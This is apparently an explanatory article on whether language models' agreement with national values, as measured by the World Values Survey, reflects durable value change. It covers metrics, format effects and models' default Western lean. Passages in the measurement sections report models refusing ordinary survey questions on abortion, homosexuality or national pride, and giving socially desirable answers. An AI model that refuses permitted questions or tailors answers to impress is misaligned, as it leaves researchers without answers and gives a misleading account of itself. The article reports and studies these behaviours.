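# Cross-cultural value alignment of language models: surface agreement and whether it generalises

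## What it means for a language model to share a culture's values

Cultural value alignment is agreement between a language model's answers or behaviour and the values common in a given population. A language model is a program that writes text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. People in many countries ask these assistants questions that have no purely factual answer, such as whether to move a parent into a care home, how strictly to raise a child, or whether the government should admit more immigrants. What counts as a good answer differs between places, so developers and researchers try to make models reflect the values of particular countries and regions. They usually tell the model which country to represent, or train it on survey answers from people there.

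Some definitions of cultural alignment are stricter than others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects common beliefs in a culture about what is desirable and proper. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) requires the model's responses to match the whole distribution of judgments in a community, including disagreements, across a wide range of culturally sensitive situations. Much of the research measures only agreement on questionnaire items, and it is unclear how well that agreement generalises. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) improves survey agreement by optimising prompts, but leaves open when such gains carry over beyond questionnaires.

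### The training stages, and where values enter

In pretraining, the first stage of development, a model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. The text expresses values, although nobody chooses them at this stage. A collection with far more American than Nigerian writing also has far more examples of Americans arguing about family, religion and work. As Khan and colleagues recount, early studies found that models tend to reflect the values of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies.

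In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example requests with the answers they want, and training makes those answers more likely. The model can now pick up values from the people or models that wrote the answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this process in four small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify every reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. When one Llama model was trained on real conversations between users and an older OpenAI chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral reply on immigration rose by 0.38, and was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model was instead trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written task instructions, its probability of a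 neutral reply hardly changed, while its probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration. The model trained on the chatbot conversations probably picked up the older chatbot's non-committal manner.

In preference optimisation, developers train a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make the better one more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, rewards the model for raising the preferred answer's probability more than the rejected one's, relative to the starting model. If both answers express the same values, the model can learn little about values from comparing them, and Bhatia and colleagues found that this is usually the case in standard preference data. They conclude that preference optimisation rarely realigns the values set by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This slightly overstates their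 results, since one algorithm raised support on climate-change questions by 0.27. When they built pairs whose answers expressed contrasting values, preference optimisation could reshape the model's stances.

Collecting preferences in the target country does not solve this by itself. Yao and colleagues examined the explanations people gave for choosing between model answers in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. People do not always state their real reasons, so 11.4% may be too low. Still, a developer who gathers ratings in Jakarta will probably learn mostly which answers Indonesians find useful.

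### Surveys and theories of human values

To judge whether a model agrees with Nigerians, a researcher has to know what Nigerians think. The usual source is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has interviewed people around the world about politics, religion, family and work since 1981. Its seventh wave began in 2017. The data from that wave and a European sister survey together cover more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. An eighth wave started in January 2024, with work planned into 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page. Studies that use wave 7 therefore compare current models with opinions several years old.

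One WVS question lists eleven qualities that children can learn at home, including good manners, hard work, imagination and obedience, and asks, "Which, if any, do you consider to be especially important?" Respondents may choose up to five. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares the results for 24 countries. In Nigeria, 58% of respondents chose obedience, as did 57% in Mexico and 56% in Egypt, compared with 21% in the United States, 12% in the United Kingdom, 6% in China and 3% in Japan. The reputation of Confucian family ethics would probably lead people to expect much higher figures for China and Japan. The question doesn't cover what adults owe their parents, and because respondents can choose only five qualities, they may leave out others they value. The answers also change over time. In Britain, the share choosing obedience fell from 50% in 1998 to 11% in 2022.

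The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed survey answers like these into the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free individuals are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives. Countries have kept stable positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, even as growing prosperity and education moved many of them towards secular and self-expression values.

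Researchers also borrow from two older theories. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* scores countries on six dimensions, each on a scale of roughly 0 to 100:

- individualism: how far people feel independent rather than part of a larger whole
- power distance: how far the less powerful accept and expect that power is unequal
- masculinity: how far a society endorses force and expects men to be tough
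- uncertainty avoidance: how anxious the unknown makes people, and how much they want fixed habits
- long-term orientation: how far people see the world as changing and prepare for the future
- indulgence: how far people feel free to enjoy life rather than bound by duty

In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) starts with individuals and identifies ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with conflicting values opposite each other. For example, an act that serves self-direction tends to work against conformity. Everyone holds all ten values to some degree, but people rank them differently.

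These tools describe different things, which is easy to forget when all of them are used as benchmarks. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) places Hofstede's dimensions at the level of cultures and Schwartz's values between the individual and the universal. Japan's individualism score describes the country as a whole, so a model that reproduces it has not necessarily learned to answer as any particular Japanese person would.

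### Country as a stand-in for culture

Most of this research uses country as a proxy for culture. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), which tests GPT-4 on social norms from four countries, calls this the most common proxy in the field and uses it while admitting its limits. Some benchmarks use cruder categories. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label and another for equating Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture".

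The main thing the proxy hides is disagreement among compatriots. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies based on Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Yao and colleagues surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On Schwartz's values, the average gap between demographic groups inside one culture was 0.306, nearly as large as the gap of 0.354 between cultures. (The four are neighbours, three of them with a shared Confucian history, so a sample that included Nigeria or Sweden might show wider gaps between cultures.)

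Some methods discard disagreement within a country altogether. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) reduces each country's answers to a majority vote before comparing a model with them. On the obedience item, that rule would turn Nigeria's 58% into a yes, and the target would not reflect the other 42% of Nigerians.

Knowing the country is still useful. The gap between 58% and 3% is large, and a model that gave the same answer for Nigeria and Japan would be wrong about at least one of them. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) sensibly calls value surveys, prompt language and personas "partial windows" on a culture.

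### Three aims that studies often mix

A developer who wants a model to reflect Egyptian values may mean that it should describe those values accurately. For example, if asked how many Egyptians consider obedience especially important in a child, it should answer a little over half. The developer may instead want the model to answer as Egyptians would when instructed to. Researchers test this ability with country prompting, an instruction to answer as a person from a named country would, or with a persona, a short description of a person (age, religion, country and so on) for the model to adopt. Or the developer may care about default answers, the answers the model gives when nobody has told it to speak for any country or group. In that case, its ordinary advice to a user in Cairo should follow values common in Egypt.

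Success at one aim does not guarantee success at another. A historian can report Victorian opinion on divorce, and write a convincing letter in a Victorian's voice, without sharing that opinion. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between evaluating what a model knows and evaluating what it does.

The training method of Xu and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the aims. They had a Llama 3 model answer nearly 13,000 questions, first with no country named and then as a person from each of 18 countries, and trained it on the answers that changed. Both the training examples and the test prompts named the country, so any improvement was in answering for a country on request. The tests didn't measure what the trained model would say when no country was named.

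A language model may describe what people believe their community expects better than what they privately value. Yao and colleagues asked participants to report both, and the two profiles were similar but not the same. When language models simulated members of these communities, the simulated profiles were closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values in nearly every culture tested.

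A language model can report a culture's values and voice them on request without following them in its own advice. Suppose a company trains a model on survey answers from a country where most people agree that grown children should follow their parents' wishes. When told to answer as a person from that country, the model agrees too. Then a 26-year-old user there writes that a firm in another city has offered her a job and that her parents want her to refuse. The model tells her that it is her life and that she should take the job. Nobody could have predicted this advice from the model's survey score, though whether it ought to follow the local view is a separate question.

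### Superficial conformity and durable value change

The invented model shows superficial conformity, which is agreement that appears on the prompts researchers used for training or testing but fades when the wording, topic, task or setting changes. Durable value change persists across wordings, topics, tasks, long conversations and further training. The literature has no standard definition of either term. Both describe behaviour that an outsider can observe, so researchers can use them without taking a position on whether a model "really" holds values.

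To tell them apart, a researcher compares the trained model with the original on prompts unlike those in the training data. If the trained model's answers slide back towards the original's, the conformity was superficial. If they stay where training moved them, that is evidence of durable change, but only for the kinds of change the researcher tried. Five matter most:

| What changes | What it could mean for the invented model |
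|---|---|
| Wording | The same question about parents' wishes, with the answer options in reverse order or in a user's own words |
| Topic | A question about religion or corruption, when the training answers covered only family life |
| Population | Older or rural people in the same country, a neighbouring country, or speakers of another language |
| Task | Advice to the user with the job offer, in place of a survey answer |
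| Time or further training | The fortieth message of a conversation, or the same model after an update that taught it to write better code |

Part of this list corresponds to three assumptions that Khan and colleagues identify behind survey-based evaluations. Stability means that a result holds when the format changes but the meaning does not. Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means that prompts can reliably make a model take up a culture's perspective. They do not list new populations or later training as separate assumptions.

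Agreement might fail to carry over to new cases because the same answer can rest on different values. Yao and colleagues describe two participants, one from Singapore and one from China, who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean participant cared about accuracy, while the Chinese participant cared about public safety and social order. They might well disagree about whether to suppress a true but alarming report. Training a model on their shared answer gives it no evidence about which reason to apply in that case.

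Agreement can also be a coincidence. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every cultural dimension. India looked like the best-aligned country when judged solely by distance from the human data, but only because India is close to the global average.

It is less obvious how constant a model's values should be. Schwartz holds that values, unlike norms and attitudes, transcend specific actions and situations. On that view, a durable change in a model's values should also appear in situations its training didn't cover. But when Yao and colleagues used people's answers to a Schwartz questionnaire to predict which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation, the predictions were right only about 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Measurement error may explain some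 of this low accuracy, because a language model had to translate participants' own value labels into Schwartz's ten categories. The subject also clearly mattered. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but much less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). The second result suggests that the invented model's advice about the job might not sound foreign even in societies known for respect towards parents.

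If a model has durably acquired a population's values, its answers should vary from one situation to the next roughly as that population's answers do, rather than repeat the survey answer everywhere. Checking this requires answers from people in that population about the same situations, which the standard surveys do not provide.

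## How agreement with a country is measured, and how far the measurement can be trusted

In most studies of cultural value alignment, researchers choose survey questions, put them to a model, convert its replies into answer options, and compare these with the answers people in a country gave. Each step involves choices, and some that look trivial can change a model's answers by more than the typical gap between countries.

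### From a survey question to a score

The seventh wave of the WVS, the usual source of human answers, covers 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Few researchers use the whole questionnaire. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) puts 101 questions to four models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 13 combinations of country and language. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* relies on a single question, about the importance of God, partly because national answers to it span nearly the whole scale. The paper avoids the questions on abortion and homosexuality, which models are more likely to refuse. Leaving these out makes a survey easier to run but less informative, because attitudes to both differ widely between countries.

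Researchers then write the prompt. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* tells the model that it is an average person from a named country and asks it to rate, for example, how important it is to have a boss one can respect. Khan and colleagues add that others will read the answer, and that the model should convince them a typical person from the country chose it. That instruction probably encourages stereotyped answers. Researchers who want the model's default answers leave the country out of the prompt.

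The same prompt can produce different replies, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, while sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how much weight unlikely words get. A researcher can compare one greedy answer only with a country's average or most common answer, but a hundred sampled answers form a distribution to compare with the national one. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, instead ask the model to imagine surveying ten random people, then count the made-up respondents' views to get a distribution.

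Finally, the researchers extract an answer from each reply. This is easy when the model returns a number. When it replies in free text, a judge, often another language model, has to interpret the answer. The researchers also need a rule for handling refusals, since dropping them can remove the questions on which countries differ most.

### What the scores measure

Suppose that on a question with four ordered options, 40% of people in a country choose option 1, 10% choose option 2, 10% choose option 3 and 40% choose option 4. A model's answers split evenly between options 2 and 3. Both averages are 2.5. Whether the model agrees with the country depends on the measure:

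| Measure | What it compares | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the most common answer | Whether the model's most common answer is also the country's | No match: people favour 1 and 4, the model 2 and 3 |
| Error of the mean | The gap between the two averages | 0, a perfect score |
| Jensen–Shannon similarity | How far the two sets of percentages overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical) | 0.39 |
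| Wasserstein-1 distance | How many steps along the scale the model's answers must move, on average, to match the human ones | 0.8 |
| Dispersion retention | The standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers | 0.37 |

When a country is split into two opposed camps, a model that describes its people as moderates can still match the country's average answer. A study that reported only averages would then show perfect agreement.

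Accuracy has a hard and a soft version, and *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) reports both. Hard accuracy is the share of the model's answers that exactly match the country's. Soft accuracy gives partial credit of $1 - |y' - y|/(n - 1)$, where $y$ is the country's answer, $y'$ is the model's and $n$ is the number of options. An answer that is one step off on a four-option scale therefore earns two thirds of a point.

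Studies also differ in whether they compare a model with a country or with individuals. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gives the model a persona for each real respondent. Accuracy then means reproducing that person's exact answer, and the mean absolute error is how many steps the model's answer is from the person's, on average.

For Jensen–Shannon similarity, let $p_k$ be the share of people who choose option $k$, $q_k$ the model's share, and $m_k$ the average of the two. Then

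$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}.$$

Some researchers take the square root of the divergence before subtracting it from 1, which would lower the result in the example to 0.22. This measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country chose option 1, a model that always chose option 2 and a model that always chose option 4 would both score 0.

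The Wasserstein-1 distance does take order into account. Where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares choosing option $k$ or lower,

$$W_1 = \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|.$$

In the example, the gaps are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8. This total corresponds to moving 40% of the model's answers from option 2 to option 1 and another 40% from option 3 to option 4.

Dispersion retention is the ratio of two standard deviations, here 0.5 and 1.36, so it measures only spread. If 70% of people chose option 1 and 10% chose each of the other three, a model with 70% on option 4 and 10% on each of the others would have a dispersion retention of exactly 1, even though its answers would be nearly the opposite of theirs.

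Many researchers prefer to show a model as a point on the Inglehart–Welzel map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reconstructs the map from ten survey items in 88 countries. Eight items cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality and abortion. The other two are an index of political priorities and an index of personal autonomy. Nguyen and Ahmad average each country's answers, put them on a common scale and apply principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the ten answers on which countries differ most, and a second, uncorrelated sum that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. They rescale the first sum ($1.81 \times \text{PC}_1 + 0.38$) to get the horizontal coordinate and the second ($1.61 \times \text{PC}_2 - 0.01$) to get the vertical one. They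 apply the same weights to the model's average answers to place it on the map.

The map makes results easy to picture, but it loses a lot of information. Because it uses only averages, the divided country and the moderate model in the example would have the same position on it. Two models can also have the same position while disagreeing on several of the ten items.

### Why a bland model can score well

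Countries rank many issues in a similar order. In Rystrøm and colleagues' data, most pairs of national answer profiles correlate at 0.7 to 0.95. A model that always gives the globally popular answer will therefore agree fairly well with almost any country, even though its answers are the same for all of them.

In Ziaei's test, which covered 12 countries and six questions, a rule that gave every respondent the question's overall most common answer was right 52.6% of the time. GPT-4o, given a persona for each respondent, was right 52.8% of the time. Giving everyone their own country's most common answer was right 63.2% of the time, which beat all 16 models tested. This second rule has an unfair advantage, because Ziaei derived it from the test answers. It also ignores any disagreement within a country.

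Accuracy on individuals can even rank a realistic program below an unrealistic one. In the 40/10/10/40 example, a program that always answers 1 matches 40% of people, while one that draws its answers from the true national distribution, without knowing who holds which view, matches only 34%. Mean error has the same flaw, since always answering 2 gives an average error of 1.3 steps, against 1.46 for the realistic program.

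One way to judge a model's agreement with a country is to check whether the model comes closer to that country's values than the global average does. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* divides a country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from that country. A model that gave the global average for every country would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, averaged over ten models. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, which means the global average would have been a closer match for them than the answers the models gave on their behalf.

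A study from outside values research supports the same conclusion. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a workplace questionnaire as Lithuanian employees, and scored how well the results preserved the patterns in the real data. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical simulation with no language model, fitted to other employees' answers, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89. Research on cultural alignment should routinely include comparisons like this.

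Random answers can look like alignment too. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave a US census survey to 43 models. Many answers depended on the labels and order of the options, and the models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. Once the researchers shuffled the order, the models' answers were spread almost evenly over all options. The models therefore seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Current models follow survey instructions much better than those older ones, but the risk remains for any question on which a model has no firm tendency.

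### Format effects as large as the gaps between countries

Khan and colleagues checked survey scores more broadly, testing the assumptions introduced earlier (stability, extrapolability and steerability) on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One test of stability used 180 opinion questions with national data from 15 countries. It reversed the order of the answer options, or asked the model for an option's full text instead of its number, neither of which alters what the question means. These changes often shifted the model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two teams that listed the same options in opposite orders could therefore name different countries as the model's closest match.

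*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports an order effect of about 0.20 on the same kind of scale, for models that answer as members of groups such as liberals and conservatives. To correct for this, the study reverses the options in half the samples. This balances out a preference for options listed late, but the resulting average combines two sets of answers that disagree.

Khan and colleagues' result shows that formatting can swamp national differences in data from models. People are sensitive to format as well, and the study did not measure how much format affects their answers to these questions, so it does not show that models are less consistent than people.

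They also looked for values in a decision, the rating of job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o rewrote the letters in opposing styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters under varying instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking for two or three sentences of reasoning had the largest effects, with 0.770 for long-term against short-term orientation and 0.487 for indulgence against restraint. Telling the model it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had an effect of 0.367 for long-term orientation. The number of points on the rating scale made less difference (at most 0.088), as did rating letters singly instead of in pairs (at most 0.168).

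Some of this variation may be reasonable. Only the hiring manager's prompt mentions "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which might well lead a model to favour long-term thinking. Reasoning before answering may also lead to a more considered judgment. Still, anyone who ran just one of these versions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model judges applicants in general.

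To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by similarity on all six dimensions, then on only some of them. With few dimensions, the new groups resembled the original ones about as much as random groups would. With more dimensions, agreement between the groupings rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groups, as expected when the partial set contains most of the same information. Human data showed the same pattern, so the weak connection between dimensions comes more from human cultures, or from Hofstede's way of describing them, than from a defect in the models. Agreement with a country on one dimension is still poor evidence of agreement on the others. For example, a model that matches Japan on individualism may be far off on indulgence.

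To test steerability, Khan and colleagues had each model answer the 180 questions as a person from each of the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. They then used a program that searches for better prompts and adds worked examples, training it on half the questions, and the ratio fell to 1.94. Even then, a model answering as a person from a given country was on average further from that country's answers than people from another country were.

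This comparison may be harsher than it looks. If the national figures are averages, they fall between the answer options and tend to be close to one another, while a model at temperature 0 gives a single option. The answers of a randomly chosen German would also be far from the German average. This mismatch probably accounts for part of the 6.14. The drop to 1.94 matters more in practice, because it means a study's conclusion about whether models can represent countries depends heavily on how much work went into the prompt.

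Khan and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. The claim came from making the model choose between saving people from one country or another. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 nationalities tested. When the scale included "No preference", the model chose it in every comparison. Either format can mislead. A forced choice can turn a negligible leaning into a ranking of nations, while a neutral option can hide a leaning that might affect the model's decisions elsewhere.

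Khan and colleagues accept that the three assumptions may hold in narrow cases, and they do not conclude that survey evaluations are "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their design before seeing results, and that others then try to overturn the findings by changing the design.

### Noise compared with what?

Nguyen and Ahmad turned the worry about instability into a number. They put the ten map questions to 12 models, using 30 versions of the instructions. Ten phrasings of "you are a human being" appeared in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds, the starting values that determine how sampling turns out. For each model $m$ and question $q$, they then computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

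$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The first term is the standard deviation of the model's answers across random seeds, and the second is the standard deviation across the 30 instructions. The denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that a model's answers vary more across seeds and instructions than the average answers vary across models.

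Three of the 120 pairs of model and question had no ratio because the model always refused. Of the other 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, and the worst was 5.56. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of its ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two. Changing only the tone moved the small model Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about as far as some countries lie from each other, but moved the similarly small Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

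Despite the label $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, the "signal" in this formula is the spread between models, which does not measure how close a model is to any country. For example, all the models might answer 7 or 8 on a ten-point question, while national averages run from 2 to 9. A model that wavers by a point would then have a ratio well above 1, even though its answers are clearly different from those of a country averaging 2. Conversely, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would get a perfect ratio of 0. To decide whether a model is closer to Japan than to the United States, a researcher would have to compare the noise with the gap between those two countries.

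The formula also adds the two kinds of noise directly, whereas statisticians would normally combine independent sources by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Nguyen and Ahmad note that the usual method would give smaller ratios, so some of the 49 pairs might drop below 1. The 42% figure is best read as a sign that the problem is common among these models, most of which are small or old.

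A question can also have a low ratio even when a model's answers to it are unstable. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the median ratio was an acceptable 0.57, mostly because several models gave the maximum score every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings.

Some models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer certain questions. Llama 3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B, a model its developers trained for Arabic, always declined the question on national pride. Treating a refusal as a stable answer would make these models look extremely reliable, so Nguyen and Ahmad exclude these pairs of model and question. At one stage they softened the question about God to get around refusals, and its median ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.45. Safety training that discourages models from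 giving opinions on divisive subjects is likely to make this kind of survey harder to use.

### Single numbers, reasoning and open answers

How a model produces its answer matters as much as how the question is presented. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small open models 143 WVS questions in English, German and Czech. He asked for either a number alone or a justification followed by a number, and used either greedy decoding or sampling.

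Libovický measured the mean squared difference between average answers, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. This difference is 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. When a Mistral model justified its answers and Libovický sampled many of them, its difference from Americans was 0.022, similar to the difference between two Western countries. With the same prompt but greedy decoding, it was 0.188, larger than the difference between Germany and Iran. He needed about 100 samples for a stable estimate, but most of the earlier studies he reviewed had used between one and ten.

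Libovický recommends justification with sampling because it resembles the way people use these models. But the set-up with the best averages had another fault, which was that its simulated Americans were more consistent in their opinions than real ones. Among people, answers to different questions are loosely correlated. For example, those who want religion to have a stronger role in society may be likelier to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, treating each conversation with a model as one respondent, and measured the distance between the model's pattern of correlations and the human one. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between national populations, but it was 1.62 for Mistral's best set-up, whose answers were too strongly correlated. Each conversation contained the whole questionnaire, so the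 model may have been keeping its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. Comparing questions one at a time would not have revealed this fault.

Libovický also found only a moderate correlation (0.465) between the squared difference and KL divergence, which is related to the Jensen–Shannon measure. The choice of formula can therefore change which model looks best.

Outside surveys, people rarely ask an assistant to pick an option from 1 to 4. Kabir and colleagues compared four formats on the ten map questions for Germany, Bangladesh and the United States: the original options, the options in reverse order, an open question that told the model to take a clear stance, and an open question that invited it to speak freely. They used GPT-4o to sort the open replies into survey options, and its labels matched the researchers' on 95.7% of a sample of 200.

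The question format often changed how closely a model matched a country. In English, GPT-4o matched Bangladesh on eight of ten questions with the original options, four with the options reversed, six when it had to take a stance, and four when it could answer freely. DeepSeek-R1 matched Germany on seven, four, three and three questions in the same four formats.

Kabir and colleagues argue that models show stronger cultural alignment in open-ended answers, but their evidence is thin. By exact match, the original format scored highest in 33.3% of the English comparisons and 20% of those in local languages, where chance alone would give 25% with four formats. With only ten questions, a single answer shifts a score by ten points. The Bengali results also appear to contain a copying error, because the last three scores for all five models repeat the first three English ones. Still, the study gives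 good reason to doubt that a multiple-choice score will predict what a model writes in its own words.

### Familiar questions and agreeable answers

Survey questions are public, so models may have been trained on them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including a 40-item version of Schwartz's. When they blanked out an item's key word, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. Nearly all the models could identify the trait or value each item measures. The GPT-5 models could also give answers that produced a requested score, with an average error of about 0.1 points, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

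Some of this is inference rather than memory, since anyone who reads English can guess that a statement about obeying rules measures conformity. A model that can produce a target score on request also may not do so unprompted. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found no link between recall and performance on their workplace questionnaire. Models rarely recited items word for word (at most 4.7%), and those that did scored no better. Han and colleagues did not test the WVS, whose questions and national results are widely available online. A model might repeat the published WVS figures for Germany from memory, which would count as accurate description but would be weak evidence of how it would advise a German user.

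Models also favour answers that make a good impression, as people do. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada and Furukawa, 2026) gave nine models personas with known personality profiles and found that the usual agree–disagree questionnaires pulled their answers strongly towards the socially preferred end. The pull weakened substantially when the models had to choose between two statements that sounded equally good. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), all three models tested gave the desirable answer more often than human respondents to a US election survey. According to *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), the effect is especially strong in instruction-tuned models and on much-studied subjects such as race and gender.

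This is a problem for cultural research because what sounds admirable varies from place to place. A model that learned what sounds good mainly from American raters might give tolerant, self-expressive answers for that reason alone, and would then look Western on the map. Paired statements would help only if people in the country concerned found both equally respectable. Paired statements also remove the neutral option, and removing it changed GPT-4o's answers a lot in the comparison of nationalities.

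### Whether surveys can measure cultural alignment at all

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) reject the whole approach in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*. They argue that survey statistics miss what a group regards as its own culture. Surveys sort people by education and class, they point out, but Portuguese people of every education level love fado music. They also object to naming the country in the prompt, since real users don't. They instead propose 327 questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, phrased as a Portuguese person would ask them. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% right when it saw only the question, and 78% when a prompt told it to assume a Portuguese context.

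The objection to naming the country is strong, and it applies to most of the survey literature. But the new test measures knowledge of facts, such as who the first king was, and its guidelines exclude disputes such as whether abortion should be legal. A model could answer all 327 questions correctly and still give a Portuguese user advice that most Portuguese people would find strange.

Other doubts concern the surveys themselves. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) points to a long debate over measurement invariance, or whether a question measures the same thing in every culture. If "respect for authority" brings to mind parents in one country and the police in another, the same score can reflect different values, in people or in models. Libovický adds that survey research assumes some link between what people say and what they do, and that nobody has established one for language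 models.

The best argument for trusting surveys is that different studies repeat their broadest finding. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map, whether they came from the United States, Europe or China. Their average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues reported for GPT models in 2024. Such similar results would be very unlikely if survey answers were pure noise.

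Replication rules out chance but not a bias that the studies share. Nguyen and Ahmad used the same ten questions as Tao and colleagues and asked them all in English, so a preference for answers that sound good in English would have appeared again. They therefore treat the Western lean as partly a product of how it was measured, and leave open whether it would persist with other questions or languages. Claims about exact positions on a cultural map are even weaker. To show that one model is closer to Japan than another, the margin of error must be smaller than the reported difference, and most published maps don't show a margin of error.

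## What models answer by default and when asked to speak for a country

In 2024, Tao and colleagues tested the default answers of five GPT models by asking them the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The prompt described the model only as an average human being. All five gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026).

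The same lean has since appeared in a much wider range of models. In mid-2026 The Economist gave the WVS questionnaire to 25 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, an Italian account of the results, all but one fell in the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were more progressive than Sweden, the most progressive country.

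The exception was Talkie, a model trained on text published before 1931. Its answers were more conservative and less secular than those of the other models, though still less traditional than those of people in Latin America or Africa. None of the 25 models reflected the values of those two regions. Talkie's position suggests that training text can greatly change where a model falls on the map. But one model is not enough to determine how much of the other 24 models' position comes from their text and how much from later training.

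A developer's stated intentions don't reliably predict a model's default answers. Gab, a far-right social network, presents its model Arya as built on Christian values and conservative principles, but Il Post reports that Arya often favours progressive positions. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok as an alternative to chatbots it considered biased. Grok 4.2 was the most conservative model in The Economist's comparison, but when The Washington Post asked several chatbots about American politics, 40% of Grok's answers were left-wing and 33% were right-wing.

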